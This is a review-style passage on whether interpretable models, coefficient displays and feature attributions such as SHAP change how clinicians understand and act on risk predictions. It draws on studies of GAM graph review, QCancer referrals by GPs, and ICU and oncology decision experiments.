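An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the decision to keep or remove a graph, alpha was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). Suppose 60% of all the doctors' votes were to keep a graph. Two votes picked at random would then differ 48% of the time. With an alpha of 0.01, two doctors looking at the same graph would differ about 47.5% of the time, so knowing one doctor's vote would barely help predict another's.

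Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement and attribute it to different standards. Some doctors kept many graphs and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only graphs that matched their medical knowledge. But different standards probably don't explain all of the disagreement. If six doctors had kept all eight graphs and the other six had kept only the four that fitted medical knowledge, alpha would have been about 0.28. The doctors may also have disagreed about which graphs contradicted medical knowledge, which the team that chose the graphs had also found hard to decide.

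Disagreement among doctors is a bigger problem than reading errors for the plan to check a model once and then use it. Better graphs and more training might reduce the errors, but doctors could all read a curve correctly and still disagree about whether to keep it. The final model would then depend on who reviewed it. Two hospitals could start with the same model, have competent doctors check it, and then give the same patient different risks.

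A panel that discussed each graph might do better than doctors voting alone. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that a team from several professions could repeat the review regularly, perhaps monthly, as new data arrive. They did not test such a panel or measure whether removing the rejected graphs would have made the predictions safer or more accurate.

The doctors also lacked information that might have settled some disagreements. To keep the test simple, the researchers left out the number of patients behind each part of a graph and the margin of error around it. Without the patient counts, the doctors couldn't tell whether a strange spike was based on six patients, and so was probably noise, or on 600, and so needed an explanation. The data came from a hospital in another country, and the doctors may not have known enough about how that hospital worked to explain an odd curve.

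Even a panel that agreed could make mistakes by judging graphs one at a time. The Münster model included the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for how conscious a patient is, both as a total and as separate scores for its parts. Each had its own curve, although the scores rise and fall together. One of these curves can look wrong on its own even when they make sense together, and deleting it could make the predictions worse.

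The participants saw 8 of the model's 68 graphs, and the researchers had already cut the model down to make a review possible. A version with all 714 available inputs would have had 714 curves and more than 254,000 possible maps. That version had a 0.872 chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived, about the same as the best neural network on this task. The version with 68 graphs scored 0.850, still clearly better than the 0.794 of a logistic regression on the same 34 inputs.

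### From log-odds to risk

A doctor could answer the Münster reading questions correctly without knowing what the numbers meant for a patient. One question asked which breathing rate gave a risk of −0.154, and the doctor only had to find that height on the curve. The questionnaire gave the unit as "log10-odds", but this label may have been wrong, because Hegselmann and colleagues convert the model's starting value of −2.48 into a risk of 7.71%, which is correct only for natural logarithms. A value of −0.154 lowers the odds of death by 14% if the logarithm is natural and by 30% if it is base 10. Only one comment mentioned that the unit was hard to interpret.

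Even with the right label, log-odds are hard to turn into risks, because the same coefficient changes the risk by different amounts in different patients. In the invented infection model, high lactate adds 0.9 to the log-odds. In a patient with none of the other findings, that raises the risk of death from 1.8% to 4.3%, an increase of 2.5 percentage points. In a patient who already has the other three findings, it raises the risk from 19.8% to 37.8%, an increase of 18 points. The table shows that high lactate raises the risk, but the reader has to calculate by how much.

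Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested how well people can read a logistic model when they see its coefficients. The 36 participants were AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan, not clinicians, and should find this easier than most doctors would. Each saw the coefficients of models with two inputs, along with one set of input values and the resulting risk. The researchers then changed one input and asked whether the risk would rise or fall and by roughly how much, with 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't know" as the options.

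Each logistic model appeared beside a simplified, "linearised" version, in which a coefficient adds the same number of percentage points to everyone's risk. Participants did not know either model's type, but they had seen practice examples of how both behaved.

Most participants could tell the direction of the change for both the logistic and the linearised models, since the sign of the coefficient shows it. Most answers about the size of the change were correct for the linearised models. For the logistic models, the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, then correct ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct answers was 23 to 50 percentage points.

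The test shows that even people who build models for a living can't judge the size of an effect just by looking at its coefficient. A doctor who wants to adjust a predicted risk for something the model leaves out needs a sense of an effect's size as well as its direction. The test doesn't rule out that people can learn to use coefficients. Participants might have done better if they had known that the model was logistic, because they could then have worked out the answer.

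The linearised version is easier to read but unsuitable for many clinical models. It divides each coefficient by about 5.2, so high lactate would add about 17 percentage points to any patient's risk, provided the result stayed between 0% and 100%. It also turns every risk below about 7% into zero. Rago and colleagues give 3% as the threshold at which British guidelines advise referral for suspected cancer, so a patient with a 5% risk would be above the threshold, but the linearised version would show no risk. A points score is better for a small model because nobody has to convert log-odds.

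### What the percentages in an attribution mean

Attribution charts often show percentages, which look easier to read than log-odds, but the meaning of a percentage depends on the method that produced it. Rago and colleagues compared SHAP with occlusion on QCancer, using patients such as a 65-year-old heavy smoker with trouble swallowing and a predicted cancer risk of 31.9%. Both methods compared her with a healthy 40-year-old woman who has never smoked. Occlusion attributed 30.8 percentage points of her risk to trouble swallowing, because her predicted risk would be 1.1% without that symptom.

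SHAP starts with the healthy woman and turns her into the patient one input at a time. The two women differ in six inputs, which can change in 720 orders. When trouble swallowing comes last, it adds 30.8 points, the same as in occlusion. When it comes first, it adds very little, because a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker has almost no risk to multiply. If QCancer worked like a plain logistic regression, that increase would be about 0.2 points. The SHAP value is the average over all 720 orders, so it lies between these extremes.

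Averaging makes the SHAP values for all six inputs, unlike the occlusion values, add up exactly to the difference in risk between the two women. The drawback is that a SHAP value does not correspond to any single change in the patient. Rago and colleagues could explain an occlusion value in one plain sentence about how the risk would differ without the symptom, but they decided they could not do this for SHAP without misrepresenting it.

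They tested both methods on 69 medical students at British universities, whose average age was 22. Each student saw four patients, two with a SHAP chart and two with an occlusion explanation, either as a chart or as text. Naming the most important factor was easy, and 86% of the students got it right for at least three of the four patients. On the next page, they had to choose what a factor's percentage meant:

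- The change in the predicted risk if this factor returned to its value in the comparison patient (correct for occlusion).
- A general measure of the factor's importance, based on many combinations of the other factors (correct for SHAP).
- The share of the predicted risk that belongs to this factor.
- The average risk of patients who have this value.

Rago and colleagues report odds that correspond to about 24% correct answers for SHAP and 39% for occlusion, compared with 25% for guessing. Only the occlusion score was reliably better than guessing, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. A separate sample of 94 members of the public did no better.

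The text above each explanation described what the percentages meant, so the students had just seen the right answer. Rago and colleagues accept that the question may have been too hard, and the SHAP description in particular was vague. But a busy doctor is unlikely to read the text above a chart more carefully than a student about to answer questions on it.

The students thought they understood more than they did. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their understanding at 6.2 for the SHAP charts, 6.8 for the occlusion charts and 6.7 for the occlusion text. They also trusted the occlusion explanations slightly more, by 0.38 points. Even so, a doctor who knows only which factor ranks first may refer the right patients.

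### Displays that clinicians like

Many studies measure understanding only by asking clinicians whether they understood. In the study by Brown and colleagues, nurses and physicians gave attribution charts an average rating of +0.88 for understandability on a scale from −2 to +2, but they were not asked what the charts meant. When researchers do test understanding, clinicians sometimes read another display better than the one they prefer.

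Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026) tested 206 clinicians recruited online, in a study summarised in *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*. The model, a random forest, uses ten measurements from the previous six hours to estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. The researchers used SHAP to explain its predictions and designed three ways to show how the values changed over time: a bar chart; a force plot, which shows how the inputs raise or lower the predicted risk; and a heatmap, a coloured grid that shows the patient's measurements together with their effects on the prediction.

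| Display | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Clinicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart | 90% | 15% |
| Heatmap | 76% | about 55% |

The heatmap had the lowest comprehension score, but clinicians gave it the highest ratings for usefulness and even for ease of use. A hospital that chose the display its staff found easiest to use would therefore have picked the one they misread most often. Xian and colleagues suggest that with the heatmap, clinicians don't have to combine the measurements and the explanation in their heads. That may help on a ward, and clinicians might understand the heatmap better with practice, since they saw it only briefly. The comparison between displays is also rough, because most of the questions were probably about the heatmap. Clinicians answered 78% of the questions correctly across all the displays, which is very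 close to the heatmap's score alone.

Short explanations carry a similar risk. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular professionals found if-then rules clear and practical, but a rule with only two conditions could oversimplify the prediction and give a false sense of understanding. They mostly preferred SHAP bar charts. Many thought counterfactuals were valuable in principle but too complicated and slow for routine use.

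*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) included a model that was open by design, and clinicians liked it least. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases, looked at real records of patients with COVID-19. Two models predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. The open model was a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link related facts and tables of probabilities determine how much each affects the others. The other was a black box with two post-hoc explanations, a SHAP chart and a short decision tree.

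The tree described the model's behaviour only for patients similar to one real patient. A program built it by creating artificial patients who resembled the real one and fitting a tree to the model's answers for them. For 2 of the 50 patients in the study, the tree led to the opposite answer from the model's. The SHAP values matched the model's answer for all 50.

The clinicians rated how understandable each display was and how much it helped them decide. SHAP scored highest on both, and the Bayesian network lowest. Clinicians in infectious diseases preferred SHAP in 72% of their judgements. Those in emergency medicine preferred SHAP in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts that doctors in the field already use in their heads. Two clinicians talked through their reasoning as they worked. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on the SHAP charts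 and more than 30 on the trees, and they often skipped the network.

So a technically transparent model can still be harder for clinicians to use than an approximate explanation of a black box. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that their training video did not explain the network well enough. The network also had more than 20 inputs, so the result is weak evidence about a points score with four. As in Brown's study, the clinicians rated their own understanding instead of taking a test, so SHAP may have come first because it looked simple. Two clinicians separately rated the explanations for each patient, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three displays.

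The clinicians then said whether they agreed with each prediction. The researchers had chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, meaning that they differed from the hospital's decision at the time. The clinicians knew that some were wrong, yet they agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they objected only to wrong predictions, they accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Some of the wrong predictions were for borderline cases in which either decision was defensible. The wrong predictions also always came after five correct ones, which may have made the clinicians less careful. Every prediction was shown with explanations, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often without them.

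## Does showing the coefficients change what clinicians decide?

The closest evidence from clinicians comes from British GPs who saw risk scores from QCancer, a regression model whose code is public. They moved their own risk estimates a long way toward the model's score but seldom reversed a referral decision. A description of how researchers had built and tested the model had no clear effect on those decisions, and a chart of the model's weights did not raise trust or uptake. In a large experiment on apartment prices, lay people who could see a model's coefficients followed it no more closely than people who could not, and were worse at correcting its big mistakes.

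### How far the score moves a GP

Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, asked 157 GPs in England to judge 20 invented patients who might have bowel cancer. For each patient, the GPs estimated how many of 100 such patients would have the disease. They then rated how likely they were to refer the patient urgently, which means to a specialist within two weeks, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely). The researchers then showed them the same patient with QCancer's estimate, attributed only to "the algorithm", and let them revise both answers. GPs who wanted to keep their first answers had to type them in again, so ignoring the score saved no effort.

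The GPs' first estimates differed from the model's by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and 70% were higher. After seeing the score, GPs moved about 10 points toward it. Their mean weight of advice was 0.54, which Pálfi and colleagues, in a companion paper analysing these estimates, call one of the highest in the literature. In most of the earlier, non-medical experiments they review, the weights were between about 0.2 and 0.45.

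The 157 British GPs also adjusted their estimates when the model contradicted them. For each extra point in the gap between their first estimate and the model's, they moved about 0.67 points further towards the model, and this response weakened only slightly when the gap was large. GPs who were surer of their first estimate moved less. In an earlier study, by contrast, 15 Australian GPs used QCancer in consultations with actors, and the experienced ones said they ignored it when it conflicted with their own judgement.

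The GPs' referral decisions were much more stable. They changed their rating on the five-point scale in 26% of the 3,140 responses but reversed the decision in 3%, 47 times from referring to not referring and 48 times the other way.

| Would the GP refer the patient urgently? | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Likely or highly likely | 69% | 68% |
| Uncertain | 13% | 12% |
| Unlikely or highly unlikely | 17% | 20% |

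Rago and colleagues describe the GPs in this experiment as reluctant to trust and adopt the algorithm's advice. That description concerns the GPs' decisions, so it is consistent with the high weight of advice, which measures how much they revised their estimates. These revisions were only weakly linked to referral decisions. Each point of revision was associated with a change of 0.016 on the referral scale, so a 10-point revision was associated with less than a fifth of a step.

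One reason is that a GP can fully accept the model's estimate and still have no cause to change the decision. If a GP first estimates a patient's risk at 30%, then adopts the model's score of 5%, the weight of advice is 1, but the patient is still above the 3% referral threshold in the British guidelines. Even in the responses where GPs became less inclined to refer, their average estimate fell from 22.6% to 7.6%, still more than twice the threshold.

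Caution was another reason. The odds that GPs would change their inclination to refer were nearly three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. One GP wrote, "Low likelihood on the algorithm doesn't really influence if I change my answers". This GP didn't consider a low score a good enough reason to send home someone who might have cancer, and had no complaint about how the model worked.

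The score improved GPs' decisions by the researchers' standard. They counted a decision as appropriate if the GP was likely to refer a patient with a QCancer score of at least 3%, or unlikely to refer one with a lower score. Appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68% when "uncertain" counted as inappropriate, and from 75% to 77% when the researchers excluded uncertain answers. The researchers treated QCancer's estimate as the truth because the patients were invented and had no real diagnosis. The improvement therefore shows that GPs moved toward the model, but not whether they would have noticed a wrong score.

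### Telling GPs about the model

Half of the GPs read the short description of QCancer's origins and accuracy before they saw any patients. Of these 80 GPs, 72 said they would definitely or probably trust the model's estimates, although they had not yet seen one.

At the end, all 157 GPs rated seven statements about the algorithm from 1 to 7, such as whether they found its estimates helpful or irritating. The average was 5.1, and those who had read the description scored 0.36 points higher (P = 0.043). But Kostopoulou and colleagues found no sign that the description affected referral decisions.

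The description had little or no effect on risk estimates either. After Pálfi and colleagues adjusted for the distance between the GP's first estimate and the model's, GPs with the description moved 0.37 points further toward the score than those without it (95% confidence interval −1.17 to 1.90). Even the upper end of that interval is less than a fifth of the 10 points by which the score itself moved the estimates. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.326, so the results were about three times as likely if the description had no effect as if it had the kind of effect the researchers expected. That is only just below one third, the usual cut-off for evidence of no effect. An unplanned, simpler analysis without the adjustment slightly favored an effect.

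The GPs may already have believed what they read in the description. Before the experiment, they rated their attitude to cancer risk calculators at 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 9. They had also volunteered for a study of algorithms, so they may have viewed algorithms more favourably than most GPs do. The researchers asked about trust only among GPs who had read the description, so nobody knows whether the other half trusted the model less.

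Clinicians can give weight to an algorithm without knowing much about it. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues gave clinicians written cases of patients with advanced cancer, along with advice on how likely each patient was to die soon. Clinicians gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from a prognostic algorithm than when they believed it came from another clinician. If the word "algorithm" alone has this effect, describing the algorithm's origins has less room to increase the weight clinicians give it.

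A better attitude could still matter over a longer period. Among the 47 GPs in the QCancer experiment who had a cancer calculator in their practice software, the average attitude was 4.6 for the 19 who never used it, 5.8 for the 24 who sometimes did and 8.3 for the 4 who always did. A description that makes GPs like a calculator might therefore lead some of them to open it. An experiment that shows everyone the score can't detect that effect. But the GPs could also have come to like the calculator because they used it.

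The GPs also seem to have learned something about the model from its output alone. They assessed the 20 patients in two sessions, at least a day apart. Their initial estimates, made before they saw each score, differed from the model's by an average of 17.3 points in the first session and 15.7 in the second. Kostopoulou and colleagues think the GPs were learning how strongly particular symptoms raised the score, and some GPs wrote that they had noticed this. The improvement is small, and the experiment had no comparison group that judged the same patients without scores. Still, doctors might be able to learn a model's weights by seeing many of its predictions, a possibility that studies of explanations mostly ignore.

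### Showing GPs the weights

GPs can learn from a description where a model came from, but not why a patient's risk is 5% rather than 30%. The same research group later tested an explanation of individual predictions in *Risk prediction algorithms and clinical judgment* (Pálfi, Arora and colleagues, 2024). Alongside QCancer's prediction, GPs saw a chart of how much weight each of the patient's features carried, based on the regression coefficients. The group also examined social proof, the influence of what other people do.

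Rago and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, report that the chart did not improve GPs' trust in the algorithm or their uptake of its advice. This is the most direct test of whether clinicians rely more on a risk model when they can see its coefficients. Rago and colleagues report no sample size or effect size, so the result does not rule out a small gain.

The researchers suggested that the GPs may have had trouble understanding the chart. That is plausible, since most medical students could not say what the percentages in other QCancer explanations meant. The invented infection model shows how a chart of relative weights can confuse a reader. For the patient who is old, breathes fast and has high lactate, the three findings add 2.7 to the log-odds, and fast breathing accounts for 1.1 of that, or 41%. For a younger patient whose only finding is fast breathing, it accounts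 for 100%. A chart of these shares gives fast breathing a much longer bar for the second patient than for the first, even though its coefficient is the same for both and the second patient's risk is lower (5% versus 21%).

GPs may also have learned little from the chart, since they already know, for example, that difficulty swallowing is a warning sign of cancer of the gullet. Their mistake in the 2022 experiment was about the overall level of risk, which they usually put too high compared with QCancer. A list of the features that raise a patient's risk doesn't correct that mistake and may reinforce it. One of the invented patients that Rago and colleagues adapted from the 2024 study is a 60-year-old smoker with diabetes, abdominal pain and unexplained weight loss. QCancer puts his risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach at 2.5%, just below the referral threshold. A cautious GP who saw a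 chart of the reasons for concern would find several reasons to refer him and hardly any to wait.

To show why 2.5% is plausible, a display would have to include the model's intercept, which is the main reason the risk is low. In the infection model, the intercept of −4.0 puts the risk at 2% before any findings are added. A bar chart of coefficients usually leaves this number out, so readers can't work out the total from the bars. The GPs therefore saw only part of the model, for one patient at a time, rather than the full coefficient table that Rudin has in mind. The result counts against the idea that seeing any part of the coefficients will persuade clinicians, but it doesn't show what GPs would do with the whole model.

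### How bad is a missed cancer?

Even a GP who understood every coefficient would still have to decide how much risk justifies a referral. Suppose that referring a patient who has cancer brings a benefit *B* and that referring one who doesn't causes a harm *H*, such as worry, unnecessary tests and a longer queue for others. If the probability of cancer is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × *B* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. Referral is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which happens when *p* is above this threshold:

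$$\text{threshold} = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

A GP who thinks the benefit of referring a patient with cancer is 33 times the harm of referring one without it should refer any patient whose risk is above 1 in 34, or 2.9%, which is close to the British guideline. A GP who thinks the benefit is only 10 times the harm should wait until the risk reaches 1 in 11, or 9.1%. If QCancer gives a patient a 5% risk and both GPs believe it, the first should refer the patient and the second should not. They disagree about how to weigh benefit against harm, and the model's coefficients contain no information about that.

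GPs differ in how readily they refer patients. In earlier research by the same group, 165 GPs judged patients with possible bowel cancer and, about a year apart, patients with possible upper digestive tract cancer. Those who were more inclined to refer in one study were also more inclined to refer in the other, but their ability to tell which patients needed referral was uncorrelated between the two.

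Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, examined what lies behind this inclination. They showed nine invented patients of the same kind to 200 GPs, none of whom had taken part in the 2022 experiment. This time, GPs said how likely they were to refer each patient and then put the risk into one of four categories, from negligible to high. They then saw QCancer's estimate and could revise both answers. All 200 had read the description of the model.

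The score had much the same effect as before:

| | 2022 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPs | 157 | 200 |
| Patients per GP | 20 | 9 |
| Responses in which the inclination to refer changed | 26% | 25% |
| Appropriate decisions before the score | 63% | 69% |
| Appropriate decisions after the score | 68% | 75% |

"Appropriate" again means consistent with QCancer and the 3% threshold, and uncertain answers count as inappropriate. GPs changed their inclination about as often when they gave no number as they did in the first experiment, which suggests that asking for an exact number before the referral decision had not tied them to their first opinion.

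After the last patient, the GPs rated the benefits and harms of urgent referral at each level of risk for the patient, for the health service or society, and for the GP or practice. They also rated from 0 to 100 how bad it would be to miss a cancer and how bad it would be to refer someone unnecessarily. On average, they rated a missed cancer 61.5 points worse than an unnecessary referral.

These values predicted their referrals, even after the researchers accounted for each GP's judgment of the patient's risk. The referral rating, on a five-point scale, was 0.15 points higher for each step up the four-point scale of how much benefit a GP saw for patients. It was 0.09 points lower for each step up in the harm a GP saw to the health service. GPs who thought missing a cancer was much worse than making an unnecessary referral referred more. Judged risk was the strongest predictor, at 0.56 points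 a step. The benefits and harms GPs saw for themselves or their practice made no detectable difference.

Kostopoulou and colleagues found that the GPs' views on benefits and harms influenced their decisions both before and after they saw QCancer's estimate. The effects were slightly smaller afterwards, but the differences could be due to chance.

One weakness of the evidence on values is that the GPs rated benefits and harms after they had judged the patients. A GP who had just referred eight of the nine patients might have described referral as highly beneficial to stay consistent. The GPs also found it hard to state their values as numbers. When the researchers asked how many people without cancer they would refer to find one with it, the median answer was 33, which matches the guideline almost exactly. But 17% of the GPs said 90 or more, and the answers did not predict what GPs did with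 the nine patients. A threshold formula therefore helps explain why two doctors can act differently on the same risk, but it does not describe well how a doctor thinks during a consultation.

An explanation can therefore change a referral decision only if it changes the GP's estimate of the risk enough to cross that GP's threshold for referral. A chart could in principle help GPs understand and trust QCancer much better and still leave most referrals unchanged.

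### Visible coefficients and apartment prices

An experimenter can avoid these complications with a task where the final answer is a number and nobody has to weigh the risk of missing a cancer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, released in 2018 and published in 2021) used such a task. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 lay people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with help from a regression model.

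The model used either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients, and others saw its predicted price but not its coefficients. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two-input and eight-input models gave almost the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they could see of the model. The QCancer studies could not isolate this effect as well, and most studies of clinical explanations compare displays that differ in several ways at once.

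In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The researchers used the guesses to measure how well participants understood the model, and the gap between the model's price and participants' own estimates to measure how closely they followed it. In a later experiment, participants also estimated the price before seeing the prediction, so that the researchers could calculate a weight of advice.

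Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, as supporters of transparency expect. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than participants who saw a black box.

The researchers also included apartments whose prices the model got badly wrong. In an invented example of how this can happen, a model adds $1,000 for each square foot and $300,000 for each bathroom. It predicts $1.1 million for an 800-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and one bathroom, and $1.7 million for the same apartment with three bathrooms. Hardly anyone would pay $600,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom home. Someone who can see the coefficients has enough information to work out why the predicted price is too high.

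In the experiments, however, participants who saw the coefficients were less able to detect and correct such mistakes than those who didn't. The researchers think the most likely reason is information overload. Participants busy following the arithmetic may not notice that the apartment is odd. Because the arithmetic is correct, the result may also look more reasonable than it is.

This differs from the asthma case, in which an open model helped people find a dangerous error. Caruana and colleagues were looking for faults and studied the model as a whole, outside any single decision. The apartment participants had to check the model while using it to estimate a price. Seeing the coefficients could help someone reviewing a model but distract someone using it to make a decision.

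### From apartments to patients

Seeing the coefficients helped people understand the model in the apartment study, but this benefit may be smaller with risk models. A coefficient in dollars adds the same amount to every price, so the sum is easy. With log-odds, even the AI professionals tested by Dervovic and colleagues mostly failed to judge the size of a change. A points score with a lookup line would be a fairer medical counterpart to the two-input price formula, but the GPs in the QCancer studies were not given one.

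It is harder to say whether the harm carries over to clinicians. Doctors know much more about patients than online workers know about New York apartments, so they may notice a strange combination of findings immediately. They are also responsible for the result, which gives them a stronger reason to check. But they have less time, and they have to listen to the patient during the consultation. If overload caused the problem, it may be safest to show clinicians the coefficients before they start using the model, as in the plan to have doctors review risk curves once. During the consultation, a warning that the patient's findings are unusual might then be more useful than the coefficients. None of the QCancer experiments compared showing the coefficients beforehand with showing them during the consultation.

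The GP experiments also could not have revealed the harm, because they treated QCancer's estimate as correct for every patient, so a GP who moved toward it always counted as improving. In the apartment study the model did make real errors, but the participants were not clinicians. Neither kind of study shows whether visible coefficients make a doctor more or less likely to catch a wrong risk score.

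The 2022 experiment also did not test whether visible coefficients help a doctor adjust the score for something the model omits, as Rudin expects. The researchers deliberately limited the clinical details to facts that QCancer uses, so that the GPs' estimates and the model's would be comparable. This left the GPs with no extra finding to adjust for. In their comments, 21 of them asked for the results of further investigations, which a GP in a real surgery could have ordered. A fairer test of Rudin's argument would give GPs such a result, show half of them the full list of QCancer's inputs and weights, and measure whether that half adjusted the score by a more sensible amount.

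## Do feature attributions change decisions more than the bare prediction?

Adding an explanation to the same advice sometimes increases its influence on clinicians and sometimes doesn't. The explanation made no measurable difference in one experiment on survival estimates and one on drug doses, but it did in one on heart attacks and one on blood products for surgery. The four experiments differ in how much information the advice contained on its own and in what the explanation added. None shows that an attribution made clinicians better at telling good advice from bad.

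### What a bare prediction does

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, measured how a prediction without an explanation affected 51 American oncologists who treat lung cancer. This provides a baseline for judging what an explanation adds. Each oncologist read descriptions of three invented patients with advanced disease. For each patient, they estimated survival in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress, and whether they would discuss the patient's wishes for later care (advance care planning). They then saw the same case with one added sentence giving an invented algorithm's prediction, without reasons, and answered again.

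The sentence gave a range in months, such as 18 to 24, compared the patient with the oncologist's other patients, or did both. The researchers took a reference survival time for each patient from a published lung cancer index, which they had adjusted on the advice of specialists. They scored an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of that time. For a patient with a reference survival of 21 months, any answer from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate.

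| What the oncologists saw | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| The case alone | 55% |
| The case and a comparison with other patients | 57% |
| The case and a range in months | 82% |
| The case, a range and a comparison | 88% |

Accuracy rose from 55% to 76% across all three versions of the sentence. The comparison alone had almost no effect, which is unsurprising because an oncologist cannot tell from "a poor prognosis" whether to write down four months or ten.

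In this experiment, accuracy is nearly the same as reliance on the range, because the range was always centred on the reference figure and an oncologist who copied its midpoint was accurate by definition. Even so, 18% of the estimates from oncologists who saw only the range were inaccurate. Oncologists named the algorithm as the main factor behind their revised estimates in only 20% of cases.

The oncologists hardly changed their recommendations after seeing the prediction. Beforehand, they recommended care planning in 82% of cases and palliative care in 70%. Afterwards, they changed about two of 153 answers on care planning (1.3%) and about one of 153 on palliative care (0.7%).

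Recommendations for the sickest patient, whose reference survival was 4.5 months, could hardly improve, since 98% of the oncologists already recommended care planning and 94% palliative care. Only 43% recommended palliative care for the healthiest patient, but the algorithm predicted that she would live 30 to 40 months, which is no reason to refer her sooner. Guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients regardless of life expectancy, so a better survival estimate could not correct an oncologist who thought it was too early for them.

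Parikh and colleagues offer other reasons too. The oncologists may have stuck to an answer they had just given, or the new estimate may not have crossed their threshold for acting, as often happened with the GPs and QCancer. The researchers recommend adding explanations and evidence that the algorithm has been validated. They tested neither, and their results give some reason to doubt that explanations would be enough, because most of the oncologists who saw a figure in months adopted it without an explanation. They also note that in real clinics, programmes that give doctors unexplained predictions as part of an effort to change their habits have increased care planning and palliative care.

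### Random reasons for a survival estimate

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) directly compared explained and unexplained predictions. They gave 32 anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors in Vienna the paper records of 59 real patients who had been critically ill on ordinary wards, and four hours to assess them all. For each patient, the doctors estimated the probability of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and revised their own. They then chose between intensive care and palliative care, knowing that the pandemic had made beds scarce.

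For each patient, physicians saw a predetermined estimate, either with or without an explanation, at random. They believed that the two versions came from independent AI systems. The researchers expected the explained system to have more influence. Its median weight of advice was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the unexplained one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.115). Physicians kept their original estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved halfway toward the system's estimate.

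The explanation was a chart that ranked real and fictional factors by importance, with all the values generated at random by the researchers. The experiment therefore tested whether physicians would give advice more weight if it came with reasons of any kind, and they did not. The result is much weaker evidence about the effect of accurate attributions. Some physicians questioned the factors in the chart, so a bad explanation may have reduced the system's influence where a good one would have increased it.

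Physicians did report more trust in the system with the random chart. In February 2023, at least seven months after the last session, Laxar and colleagues asked them to recall how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the system with the chart a median of 7 out of 10 and the one without it 4 (P = 0.007). After so long, their answers may partly reflect what they thought they should have felt. Still, a hospital choosing between the systems by this survey would have picked the one with the meaningless chart, even though its doctors would have relied on it no more than on the other.

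Physicians who said at the end of the session that they trusted the software more also tended to give its advice more weight (a correlation of 0.56). Their ratings of how much it had influenced them correlated more strongly with that weight (0.81). Such ratings can therefore help researchers identify the physicians who rely on a system most, but not the display that makes physicians rely on it.

The advice moved survival estimates by a median of 4 percentage points, enough to affect the admission decision for some patients but not others. In the researchers' statistical model, a physician who rated survival at 30% had a 5% chance of choosing intensive care, one who rated it at 51% had an even chance, and one who rated it at 71% had a 95% chance. Moving from 51% to 55% therefore raises the chance of admission from about one half to nearly two-thirds, while moving from 80% to 84% changes almost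 nothing because the patient would be admitted anyway. Laxar and colleagues compared the two systems by weight of advice, not by admissions, so they could have missed a small effect on borderline patients.

They had also expected tired physicians to defer to the computer more. The physicians' median time per decision fell from 198 seconds at the start to 152 by the last patient, but they gave the advice the same weight throughout.

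### Choosing a dose

A similar experiment by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used genuine explanations. Its system, the AI Clinician, recommends treatment rather than estimating risk, so the results apply only indirectly to risk models. The AI Clinician was trained on 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sorts patients into 750 groups by condition and suggests doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

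The researchers asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both treatments for 16 patients, the first four of them for practice. Sometimes the doctors saw only the patient's data, and sometimes they also saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw different versions of the same case, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

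| Added to the patient's data | Change in fluid (ml an hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

These figures measure how far doses differed, in either direction, from those of doctors who saw only the patient's data. Both AI versions made a statistically significant difference, but adding the explanation to the recommendation had no further effect. Doctors spent an average of 83 seconds on a patient with the explanation and 79 without it, which suggests they did not study it for long.

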